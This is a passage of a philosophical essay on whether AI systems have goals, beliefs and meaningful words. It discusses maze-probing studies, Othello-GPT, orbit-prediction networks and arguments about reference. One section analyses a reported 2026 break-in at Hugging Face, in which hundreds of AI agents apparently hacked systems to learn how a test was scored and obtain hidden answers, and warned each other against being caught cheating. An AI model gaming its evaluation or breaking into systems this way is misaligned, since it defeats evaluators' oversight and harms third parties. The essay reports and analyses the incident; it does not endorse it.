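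Such experiments can only distinguish between the goals we have thought of, and there are always more. The agents might have been heading for the end of the level, for the wall there, or simply to the right. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make this point about the mouse. It might want this particular piece of cheese or any piece, and cream cheese might or might not do. It might want to eat the cheese now, to have it for later, or only to stop being hungry. They see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added.

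The difficulty is worse when we try to tell means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect an outcome only through certain intermediate events, the agent scores at least as highly for those events as for the outcome. For example, if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's events must be at least as high as its score for next week's. So a high score for reaching the cheese's square doesn't show that the mouse values being there for its own sake.

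Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement only shows how well a system fits the model we chose. Part of this is right, and MacDermott and colleagues say something similar. They treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that it may be low only because we overlooked the relevant variable. But it doesn't follow that one attribution is as good as another. Someone who said the CoinRun agents were pursuing the coin would have made a wrong prediction. As with the frog, there may be no fact about exactly how finely to describe the goal, but many descriptions are still plainly wrong.

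Their other objections vary in strength. One is that a mouse in a world without cheese is indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese, which is the same problem we met with the fountain. They also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculations soon become unmanageable, but this doesn't show that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't say that it does. A mouse might also want the cheese and be bad at finding it. For this problem they describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a system can do, then checks how much of that ability it uses for the task.

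### Looking inside

If behaviour doesn't settle what a system's goal is, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining the system's internals will. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the same goal can take many different physical forms. But it is hard to identify a task from raw weights, and they tried only two kinds of program. Better programs might succeed, as might programs that examine the activity the weights produce.

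They argue that a creature can reach a goal without representing it. They describe recordings from the brains of mice, in which cells tracked how far the animal had got through a task, whatever the goal was. They also imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. In their view, its goal is still cheese, because a creature's surroundings help determine what its goal is.

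Theories of content differ about this mouse much as they do about the frog. If content depends on what rewarded the mouse's learning, the mouse represents cheese, but if it depends on what the mouse's senses can pick out, the mouse represents yellow. This may be a reason to distinguish two uses of "goal", one for the function of behaviour and one for what a state is about. A mouse's behaviour can have the function of getting cheese even if none of the mouse's states is about cheese.

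In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They had it move one square at a time towards a goal in text mazes measuring 7 to 15 squares on each side. It made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls. But its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, so the model didn't depend on one familiar layout.

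Arghal and colleagues also put keys in some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up 17 per cent of the time, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour is harder to describe with a single goal because, although "reach the goal square" predicts most of its moves, some of its errors are too regular to treat as random.

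The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read information from a network's activity. A probe took the coordinates of a square and the model's activity at a point before its written reasoning began, and classified the square as a wall, the goal, the model's own position or empty. It was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and it usually placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true positions. This gave the researchers a rough map of the maze as the model seemed to represent it, which they could compare with the real maze.

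On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best ones according to the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58 per cent were right according to the map. These moves look like cases of misrepresentation, as when Joe goes to the cupboard for apples that aren't there because he is wrong about where they are, though he wants them as much as ever.

However, the model's moves fitted the real maze, with about 87 per cent correct, even better than they fitted the map. We would expect the reverse if the model was steering by the map. Arghal and colleagues reply that they had reduced a blurred map to one best guess about each position, and that the fit improves when they allow for several guesses. That is reasonable, but allowing several guesses also makes it easier for a move to count as correct. The 58 per cent also probably includes some wrong moves that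 were right on an inaccurate map only by luck.

The other reason is that a probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. To check whether the model used the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the places where their probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at the text of the maze or immediately before the answer. So they haven't shown that the model uses the map they found.

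They also found signs of plans. Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its internal activity. After the written reasoning, it got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It did much worse on longer sequences, but using activity from before the reasoning, it still got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Over the course of the reasoning, the next move became easier to read from the model's activity, while the map became harder to read. We would expect this of a system that used information about the maze to choose a move, though it doesn't prove that this one did.

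### The attack on Hugging Face

A maze is a simple setting with a goal that the researchers chose. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a much messier test of whether talk of goals and beliefs helps us predict anything. Scientific American reported that an OpenAI agent had broken in to obtain hidden answers to a test. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

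These explanations lead to different predictions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, but within hours of starting to exchange messages they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. If they had only wanted answers, they should have handed them in and stopped. They did neither, and the attack began days later. According to METR, the agents believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had got an answer and would fail them for cheating. This belief explains why they kept looking for information about the scorer, and why some of them warned newcomers not to look at the answers. That warning would make no sense if they only wanted answers.

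The belief was false. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. To explain what they did, we therefore need their mistaken view of the scorer as well as their goal of passing, because that goal and how scoring actually worked don't explain it. We can test this explanation: similar agents that learned there was no such check should hand in their answers and lose interest in how the scorer works.

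Not every agent fits this account. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, confirms in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining, but adds that some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access that they could share with others. The evidence about the agents' reasons comes largely from what they wrote while they worked, and METR had to sort through it using other AI systems, which were often unreliable. An agent's sentence about the scorer might have only derived intentionality, but there is a case for taking it seriously because the agents' actions over several days fitted what they had written.

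The incident started a public argument about whether to use mental words for AI at all. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, describes the reaction to a popular account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which the agents "felt" time passing and formed "civilizations". The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". Other critics said such language goes beyond the evidence or shifts blame away from the company. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied that thinking of these systems as mere tools is also dangerous, because we will then expect them to be more passive than they are.

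Both sides have a point, because only some of the disputed phrases help us predict what the agents did. "They believed the scorer would check" does help, and without it we would need a longer description. "They became giddy with excitement" doesn't help us predict anything more, and it suggests that the agents had feelings. Someone can accept the claims about what the agents believed and were trying to do while rejecting the claim about how they felt.

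We also can't tell from the explanation whose goals these were. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the behaviour was "rogue" in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He distinguished this from a model developing malicious goals of its own. Shea would say that the agents were still acting for a purpose people had imposed on them.

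### What a goal needs from beliefs

A goal can be absent in the way our working definition requires. The mouse may never reach the cheese, and if we describe the world as a creature takes it to be, the creature can even pursue something that doesn't exist. This alone barely distinguishes the mouse from the pane of glass, which may never break. But unlike the glass, which has no alternative way to bring about its breaking, the mouse changes what it does when its usual route no longer leads to cheese.

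Goals also have some aspectual shape, since we can often find out that a creature is pursuing one thing and not another that usually goes with it. Moving cheese away from yellow squares can show which of the two a creature is pursuing, but only because they are different things. A test like this couldn't separate Oedipus's desire for Jocasta from a desire for his mother, because Jocasta is his mother. To find out how his desire presents her, we would have to tell him who she is and watch what he did next. That experiment works only on someone with beliefs about her that the news could change.

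A goal alone doesn't give a system the capacity to misrepresent, because an unsatisfied desire isn't a mistake. If the mouse runs to an empty corner because it takes the cheese to be there, the mistake is in whatever state directs it to that corner, and that state has to be a record like the detective's.

Some systems reach their goals without representing their surroundings. The float in a cistern rises with the water and closes the valve, but nothing in it represents a water level that could differ from the real one. A system that can find a new route when the old one is blocked is harder to explain this way, because it seems to need some state that tracks where things are when it can't sense them directly. A critic who says that a machine "only optimises" has to show that it works like the float, which requires examining how the machine chooses what to do.

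## Whether accurate prediction is enough

Critics of language models complain more often that the models only predict than that they only optimise. A predictor seems to need states that can match the world or fail to match it, which a cistern's float lacks. One could therefore reply that no system could predict so accurately unless its states were about the things it predicted. Whether this reply works depends on how we measure accuracy and on what the predictions are accurate about.

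### Two rain forecasters

The usual measure of predictive accuracy is log loss, which depends on how much probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the loss is −log p when it rains and −log(1 − p) when it stays dry. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.357 nats if it rains and 1.204 nats if it doesn't. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that pretraining minimises next-token cross-entropy, which is the average log loss over all the tokens in the training text.

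If the real chance of rain is q, the average loss is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

This is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by giving the real chance. Even then the loss isn't zero, because the weather is partly unpredictable.

Now suppose that air pressure sets the chance of rain, which is 0.7 when the pressure is low and 0.3 when it is high. One forecaster always gives 0.7. Another measures the pressure and adjusts its forecast to match. Their average losses are:

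| Forecaster | Low pressure (chance 0.7) | High pressure (chance 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.950 |
| Tracks the pressure | 0.611 | 0.611 |

Suppose two systems forecast the weather, but only one has a state that varies with air pressure. In a month of low pressure, they make the same forecasts and get the same score, so we can't tell them apart by their accuracy until the weather changes.

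Accuracy in varied conditions is better evidence. If low and high pressure were equally common, the best constant forecast would be 0.5, with an average loss of 0.693, so training would favour a forecaster that tracked the pressure. But if swallows always flew low when the pressure was low, training would equally favour a forecaster that tracked how high they flew, which is the same problem as with the cheese and the yellow square.

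The loss also compares the forecast with a record of the weather, not with the weather itself. Suppose the rain gauge misses one rainy day in ten. When the chance of rain is 0.7, the gauge will record rain on only 63 days in a hundred, so a forecast of 0.63 will get a better score than 0.7. Similarly, a language model's training compares its predictions with text. If a tenth of the texts that contain "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", the model gets the lowest loss by giving "Sydney" a probability of a tenth, even though Sydney is not the capital.

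### When a forecast is wrong

If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and the day stays dry, whether it has misrepresented anything depends on the content of the forecast. If the content is that it will rain, the forecast was wrong, but if the content is that the chance of rain is 0.7, one dry day doesn't make it wrong, since we should expect three in ten such days to be dry.

On the second reading, a wrong forecast can have a lower loss than the correct one. When the pressure is high, the correct forecast for rain is 0.3, so a forecast of 0.7 is wrong even on days when it rains. On those days, though, the forecast of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.357, while the correct forecast has a loss of 1.204. So we can't tell whether a probabilistic forecast was mistaken from its loss on a single occasion.

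This reading assumes that rain has an objective probability for the forecast to match. Someone who thinks the weather is fully determined could say that 0.7 only expresses the forecaster's confidence. No single forecast would then be true or false, though a long series could be badly calibrated, for example if it rained on only 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.7.

The pressure-tracker's inner state is a clearer case of misrepresentation. If its barometer sticks at "low" while the pressure rises, and the state represents the pressure as low, then the state is false whether or not it rains. So it may be best to look for misrepresentation in the states that lead to a predictor's predictions, not in the predictions themselves. The same could be true of a language model.

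### Brains as predictors

"It only predicts" is a risky objection, because the human brain may do much the same thing. According to a family of theories called predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive and corrects itself when it is wrong. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 model of vision, higher areas of the visual cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back the difference between the prediction and the signal. The higher areas then adjust until the difference is small. Karl Friston extended the idea to action, which can also reduce the error by changing the signal. For example, someone whose brain predicts the feel of a cup in the hand can make the prediction come true by reaching for the cup.

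These theories support an argument from parity:

1. If predictive processing is true, human brains work by minimising prediction error.
2. Humans have minds.
3. So if predictive processing is true, working by minimising prediction error doesn't exclude having a mind.

Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of brain function these theories explain. But the argument has some force even for people who reject them, because if we learned that predictive processing was true, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever thought about anything. So the fact that a system only predicts can't by itself show that it has no mind.

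The argument doesn't show that a language model has a mind. A brain predicts signals from its own senses, can act to change them, and keeps correcting itself throughout life, whereas a language model in pretraining predicts text that people wrote, and a separate program calculates its loss. These differences may matter, but a critic who relies on them is no longer objecting to prediction itself.

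Defenders of predictive processing often describe the brain's states as beliefs about the hidden causes of its signals. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when a physical system allows such a description. Roughly, we must be able to pair its states with beliefs that change as Bayes's theorem requires when new data arrive. One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation. It could, for instance, record how many more wet days than dry days there have been.

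We could interpret this counter as working out whether the chance of rain is 0.7 or 0.3. If it starts with no preference, each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each dry day divides them by the same amount. When the counter reads 3, the odds are 12.7 to 1, so it "believes" with 93 per cent confidence that the chance is 0.7. But we could equally well interpret it as choosing between 0.6 and 0.4, and then the same reading means 77 per cent confidence in 0.6. Nothing in the counter's workings favours either interpretation. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that something outside the system does, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history. Their definition also allows consistent beliefs to be false, since it doesn't mention what the world is actually like.

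### Errors that a system can detect

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, thinks that most theories of content overlook whether a system can detect its own mistakes. When a frog snaps at a speck of dirt, an observer can see the mistake, but unless something in the frog can register it, the mistake can't affect what the frog does next or what it learns. Bickhard therefore requires that the system itself be able to detect error. He explains representation in terms of anticipation. A state indicates that a certain action will have a certain result, and if the result doesn't follow, the system has discovered that the state was false.

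Predictors seem well suited to meeting this demand, because the predicted event soon happens or fails to happen, but something in the system has to compare the forecast with the outcome. The forecaster that always gives 0.7 doesn't do this. Suppose we added a part that recorded its forecasts and the weather. After thirty days of high pressure, the record would typically show nine wet days instead of the expected twenty-one or so. The system could then detect that its forecasts were wrong, though a single dry day would not have been enough.

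A training program calculates the error in a language model's predictions and uses it to change the model's weights. Whether the system can detect the error depends on whether we count that program as part of the system. After training, the weights no longer change and nothing calculates the error. But Lin points out that developers often build a model into a larger system that carries out its outputs as actions and returns the results to the model. If such a system runs a program it has written, receives an error message and rewrites the program, it has detected an error in a fairly ordinary sense.

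Bickhard's demand would be too strong if it applied to every state separately. A woman who believes a friend's lie may die without ever being able to discover it, but her belief is still false. Bickhard can reply that she was able to discover errors in beliefs of that kind. Even so, a state can be false when nobody and nothing can detect the error, and our working definition requires only that it can be false. Bickhard gives us a reason to think that undetectable errors would be useless to the system, but that doesn't show that they wouldn't be errors.

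### Inferring too much from the training objective

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from a language model's training objective that the model only predicts tokens. For example, a network could correctly continue "48 × 27 =" with "1296" by memorising the answer, or by learning a method of multiplying that also works for numbers it has never seen. The loss would be the same either way, so the objective doesn't determine which of these the network does.

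*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that a good enough next-token predictor can do many tasks that people need intelligence to do. This could mean that the tasks need less intelligence than we thought, or that predicting the next token can need more intelligence than we thought. We can't decide between these interpretations from the training objective alone.

It would be equally wrong to conclude that a network must multiply because multiplying would help it predict. Millière and Buckner note that some models that solve advanced mathematical problems still fail on variations of simple trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Success on familiar problems can depend on superficial patterns. To know whether a trained network multiplies, we have to find out how it produces its answers.

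### How to test for a representation

Millière and Buckner describe three tests that researchers can apply to a network's inner states, and illustrate them with grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a model has to make the verb agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Researchers can ask whether some pattern of activity in the model represents the subject as singular or plural.

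1. **The information is decodable.** Researchers train a probe to tell from the model's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. They then check that it works on new sentences.
2. **The model uses the information.** They remove the information about number from the activity and leave the rest alone. If the model used the information, its verbs should stop agreeing with their subjects. Karim Lasri and colleagues found this effect in 2022.
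3. **Errors follow from a wrong value.** Suppose the model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. The researchers check whether the probe reads "plural" from the model's activity at that point. If so, they shift the activity towards "singular" and see whether the verb becomes singular too.

The second test is needed because a network may not use what a probe finds in it, as with the maps of the mazes. The third links a mistake in the output to a mistake in a particular state. A model whose state for number was correct could still choose the wrong verb because of a later error, and we would then have no reason to say that it had misrepresented the subject.

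Passing all three tests doesn't settle the matter. When we call the activity's value "wrong", we assume that it is supposed to match the subject's number. Millière and Buckner accept that this assumption needs support from a theory of content, usually one based on a history of selection or learning. That support is easy to find here, because matching the subject's number made the activity useful for predicting verbs. But a noun's number is a fact about language, and critics usually doubt whether a model represents anything beyond language.

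### A network that learned Othello

Board games let researchers test for representations of something other than words. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. So a list of past moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on a square now.

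Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in millions of Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it only the lists of moves, not the rules or a picture of the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes could recover the whole board from the network's activity. When the researchers edited this internal representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

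These first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board state themselves. Simpler, linear probes got more than a fifth of the squares wrong. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the probes were trained to detect black and white discs, while the network mainly represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever is about to move. Linear probes trained on that distinction were right more than 99 per cent of the time. Under our working definition, this looks like a modest form of aspectual shape, since the same disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

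High accuracy can still mislead, because a probe could get many squares right based only on who played on them, ignoring any changes of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how far a probe improves on such a baseline. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached an accuracy of 0.99 and closed 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The paper also reports that the network predicted a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions.

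Othello-GPT therefore passes the first two tests. The edited boards are partial evidence that it passes the third, because a false inner board led to moves that were illegal on the real one. Better evidence would come from checking whether, when the network makes one of its rare mistakes unprompted by edits, its inner board is wrong in a way that would have made the illegal move legal.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied illegal moves directly. The network gave illegal moves a low total probability, but this rose during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at the 58th move. Probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and moves onto occupied squares from moves that trapped nothing. The network's activity also tended to change in an unusual way around an illegal move. Scored by the size of this change, a random illegal move ranked above a random legal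 one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

We can't yet say that the network uses this activity to detect its own mistakes, as Bickhard demands. It was the researchers who measured the change, and Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to show that such activity causes anything.

### A bag of heuristics

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and three colleagues found that Othello-GPT seems to work out the state of the board using many separate rules of thumb, each for a small part of the board, rather than by applying the rules of the game. For example, one neuron roughly follows the rule that if somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are the opponent's. This rule doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, so it will sometimes be wrong, but the network combines it with many others, and together they usually give the right answer.

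Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules automatically. In one layer, short rules predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons fairly well. To check that the neurons did what the rules described, the researchers switched off those that responded to a particular pattern of discs. Outside the middle of the board, this cut the probability of the corresponding move almost to zero in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with only 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. This is good evidence that the neurons help with those moves, but the effect was usually much smaller, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also has other ways of predicting moves.

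If Othello-GPT uses its inner board to choose moves, the board can represent the game even though the network arrives at it through this "bag of heuristics". The heuristics are evidence against the idea that the network follows one simple procedure that works for every position, and some people also take them to show that it has no real model of the board. But how a state is produced is a separate matter from whether it represents anything. Human vision also relies on cues that sometimes fail, such as taking the smaller of two similar shapes to be further away, and we still accept that people see how far away things are.

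The heuristics do make it harder to say exactly what the network represents. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks a little further on a few labelled games, and looked at how the networks labelled other games. A network that represented games as boards should give the same label to two games that had reached the same board by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.703, while one that had never learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.708.

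Vafa and colleagues also trained networks of another design to draw the board. The drawings were often wrong, but they often had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks, they write, recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves can come next. We would expect this from training on prediction, which penalises a network for confusing two boards only if the confusion makes its predictions worse. The content of the network's states may therefore be coarser than the whole board, just as the frog's state may mean "small dark moving thing" and not "fly".

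### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested the same idea on planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler discovered in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force between each planet and the sun, which also explained much else. The researchers asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn this force.

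Researchers trained a network on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new solar systems (R² > 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law of gravitation, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

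The network's predictions of the force were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted these predictions. They got five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One made the force depend only on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so that distance made no difference. When they gave another learner the true masses, velocities and positions, the same method found Newton's law every time.

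This is strong evidence that a system can predict accurately without knowing what produces the things it predicts. But it isn't surprising that the network hadn't found the force. The simulations left out the small pull of the planets on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse, and a network that described orbits as Kepler did, without the force, would have predicted them just as accurately. The experiment also measured how the network learned a new task, which is only indirect evidence about the states it already had.

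Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for nearby places, and it learned this only roughly. They gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and probed its activity for the force and the shape of the ellipse.

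| Past positions the network can use | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks with a short memory carried precise information about the force, as Newton's theory would suggest. Networks with a long memory carried less precise information about the force but precise information about the ellipse, and they predicted positions far into the future more accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. Their evidence comes from probes, which show what information the networks contained but not whether they used it.

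The networks' states could still have been about something. Kepler had thoughts about planets without having Newton's theory of gravity. Similarly, if a network uses a state that tracks the shape of an orbit, that state is a good candidate for representing the orbit, even if nothing in the network corresponds to a force. But these experiments show that we can't infer from accurate predictions alone that a network represents something in particular, such as gravity.

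### What prediction training selects for

On theories that base content on selection or learning, what a state represents depends on what it was useful for during training. The training objective therefore matters to the state's content, even though we can't infer everything the trained network can do from the objective alone. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used this point to argue that a model's states don't acquire functions concerning the world from training on next-word prediction. Such a model's function is to produce likely continuations of text, so it seems to need to represent only words and how they go together.

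The language model GPT-3 could answer many trivia questions, such as who was king of England immediately before John. Butlin wrote that the model might represent that John succeeded Richard I, or only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He preferred the second explanation, partly because he expected the model to repeat common misconceptions. People could use GPT-3 to find out about kings, but on his view this can't affect what the model's states represent, because that use played no part in shaping the model.

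Butlin's claim is about why the model's states are there. He doesn't infer that the model can do nothing but predict, so he doesn't commit the redescription fallacy. But the rain forecasters suggest a reply. In changeable weather, training favours a state that tracks the pressure, even though forecasts are scored only against a record of rain. The state is there because it corresponds to the pressure, so tracking pressure may be its function, as a means to predicting the record. Butlin could answer that text is different, since word patterns might explain a model's success without facts about kings. That is plausible for a famous king, but less so for a multiplication that has never appeared in print.

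Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, similarly distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it may acquire by doing so. They suggest that Othello-GPT had to learn the rules of Othello to predict tokens, and so acquired the function of predicting legal moves. They regard this as more speculative than their main argument, which concerns what happens after pretraining.

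People who rank a model's answers in post-training usually judge them partly on truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this makes the training depend partly on how the world is, since an answer about kings ranks well only if it is accurate. On their account, the model thereby acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure to do what it is supposed to do, and not merely a disappointment to its users.

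They don't think the model's states have to be accurate to be about the world, any more than the vervet monkeys' alarm call has to be accurate to mean "eagle". They also don't think richer data would be enough. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network that learns to predict such recordings from millions of people. Its predictions might be indistinguishable from real human experience. But on their view this wouldn't by itself make the network's states about the world, because the network, like a language model in pretraining, is only continuing a record that other people's lives produced.

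One weakness in the argument is that people rank answers by what they believe, so when they share a misconception, training rewards the false answer. We could therefore say that the model acquires the function of producing answers that people approve of, rather than true ones. The answers people approve of are usually true, much as the small dark moving things a frog sees are usually flies. A defender could reply that people's approval depends on the truth whenever they know or check the facts. The argument is more convincing where approval plays no part, as when developers train a model to write programs and reward it only if the programs pass their tests.

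Another difficulty is that the model formed most of its inner states during pretraining, before anyone ranked its answers. Those states could still have acquired functions concerning the world later. Feathers probably evolved for warmth or display, and selection later preserved them in birds because they helped with flight. But to show that a particular state has the function of tracking facts about kings, researchers would need evidence that later training kept or strengthened that state because it helped the model get such facts right. Showing that the whole model was rewarded for true answers wouldn't be enough.

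## Applying the tests to language models

When a language model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", we can ask whether the sentence means anything, and whether the model believes there is a bat or wants to tell anyone about it. The answers may differ. A photocopied page contains meaningful sentences, but the photocopier has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the opposite case, a person who knows no French but pronounces French sentences phonetically. The person certainly has beliefs and desires, but it is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them.

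### The argument that the words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An expression means something on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So what they produce is meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that her statement is false. If so, the meaning of her word depends on what she intended, even when nobody could reasonably have guessed it.

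On their view, even unambiguous words need intentions, because the same marks and sounds could belong to any of infinitely many possible languages, and a speaker has to be using a particular one. But she needn't be able to describe her intention. Sita implicitly intends to say that there is an animal in the window if she says the sentence because she thinks there is one.

These examples make it plausible that intentions often decide between possible meanings, but they don't show that every speaker needs an intention of her own. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the first speaker's intention settles what Sita's report means. They think such cases are rare among people, but a model's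 words might always get their meaning from other speakers' intentions.

For the second premise, they point out that models divide text into tokens that often don't match words or meaningful parts of words. The same kind of network can also learn from proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in the network marks its input as language. They add that "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about caves or cricket, so the vector can't determine whether the model is referring to the animal or the cricket bat.

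That last claim is true only of the first step in the processing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems gave a word the same vector in every text. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, start with one vector per word but repeatedly update it to reflect the surrounding words. By the later layers, "bat" can have different vectors in texts about caves and cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these vectors are also open to endless interpretations, but so are patterns of neurons. On their own account of implicit intentions, we would have to find out whether some state of the model stands for the animal and explains why the model writes "bat".

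Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why a model's output seems meaningful. If an ant happened to trace the sentence about the bat in the sand, we would naturally read it as if a competent speaker had written it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning. We can learn from a model's sentences by reading them the same way, choosing whichever interpretation is most likely to teach us something. On this view, the sentences have only as-if intentionality.

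### Meaning inherited from speakers and designers

Most replies appeal to Saul Kripke's idea that a name refers to someone through a chain of earlier uses. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models get names in much the same way, since their training texts consist of words that people have used to refer to things.

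Kripke also required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it as others did. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark, their use of it doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the required intention must be very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. Steffen Koch thinks a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build the model to keep using words as the writers of its training texts did. According to Millière and Buckner, Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference.

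In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler objects that Koch misdescribes training, which uses texts only as data about sequences of words. We could count how often "and" occurs in works of philosophy without taking up anything their authors meant. But training, unlike such a count, enables a model to use "Kant" in new sentences much as those works do. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of its own workings, which ChatGPT said came from public documents, not introspection.

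Wheeler proposes instead that a model's words refer because of what its designers intended. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and a bank's computer sends a message addressed to "Samuel". No one at the bank is thinking of either man, but the name still refers to one of them because of how the bank and its customers set up the system. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true sentence about the temperature without intending anything. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true answers.

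One difficulty is that people can build the same model for different purposes. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine one team that wants a model only to measure how probable sentences are, and another that wants a chatbot. It seems odd that identical sentences would mean something only when the second team's model produced them. Wheeler could point to the coin detector, whose state came to mean something different when people in Panama put it to a new use, but this reply makes it especially clear that the meaning is derived.

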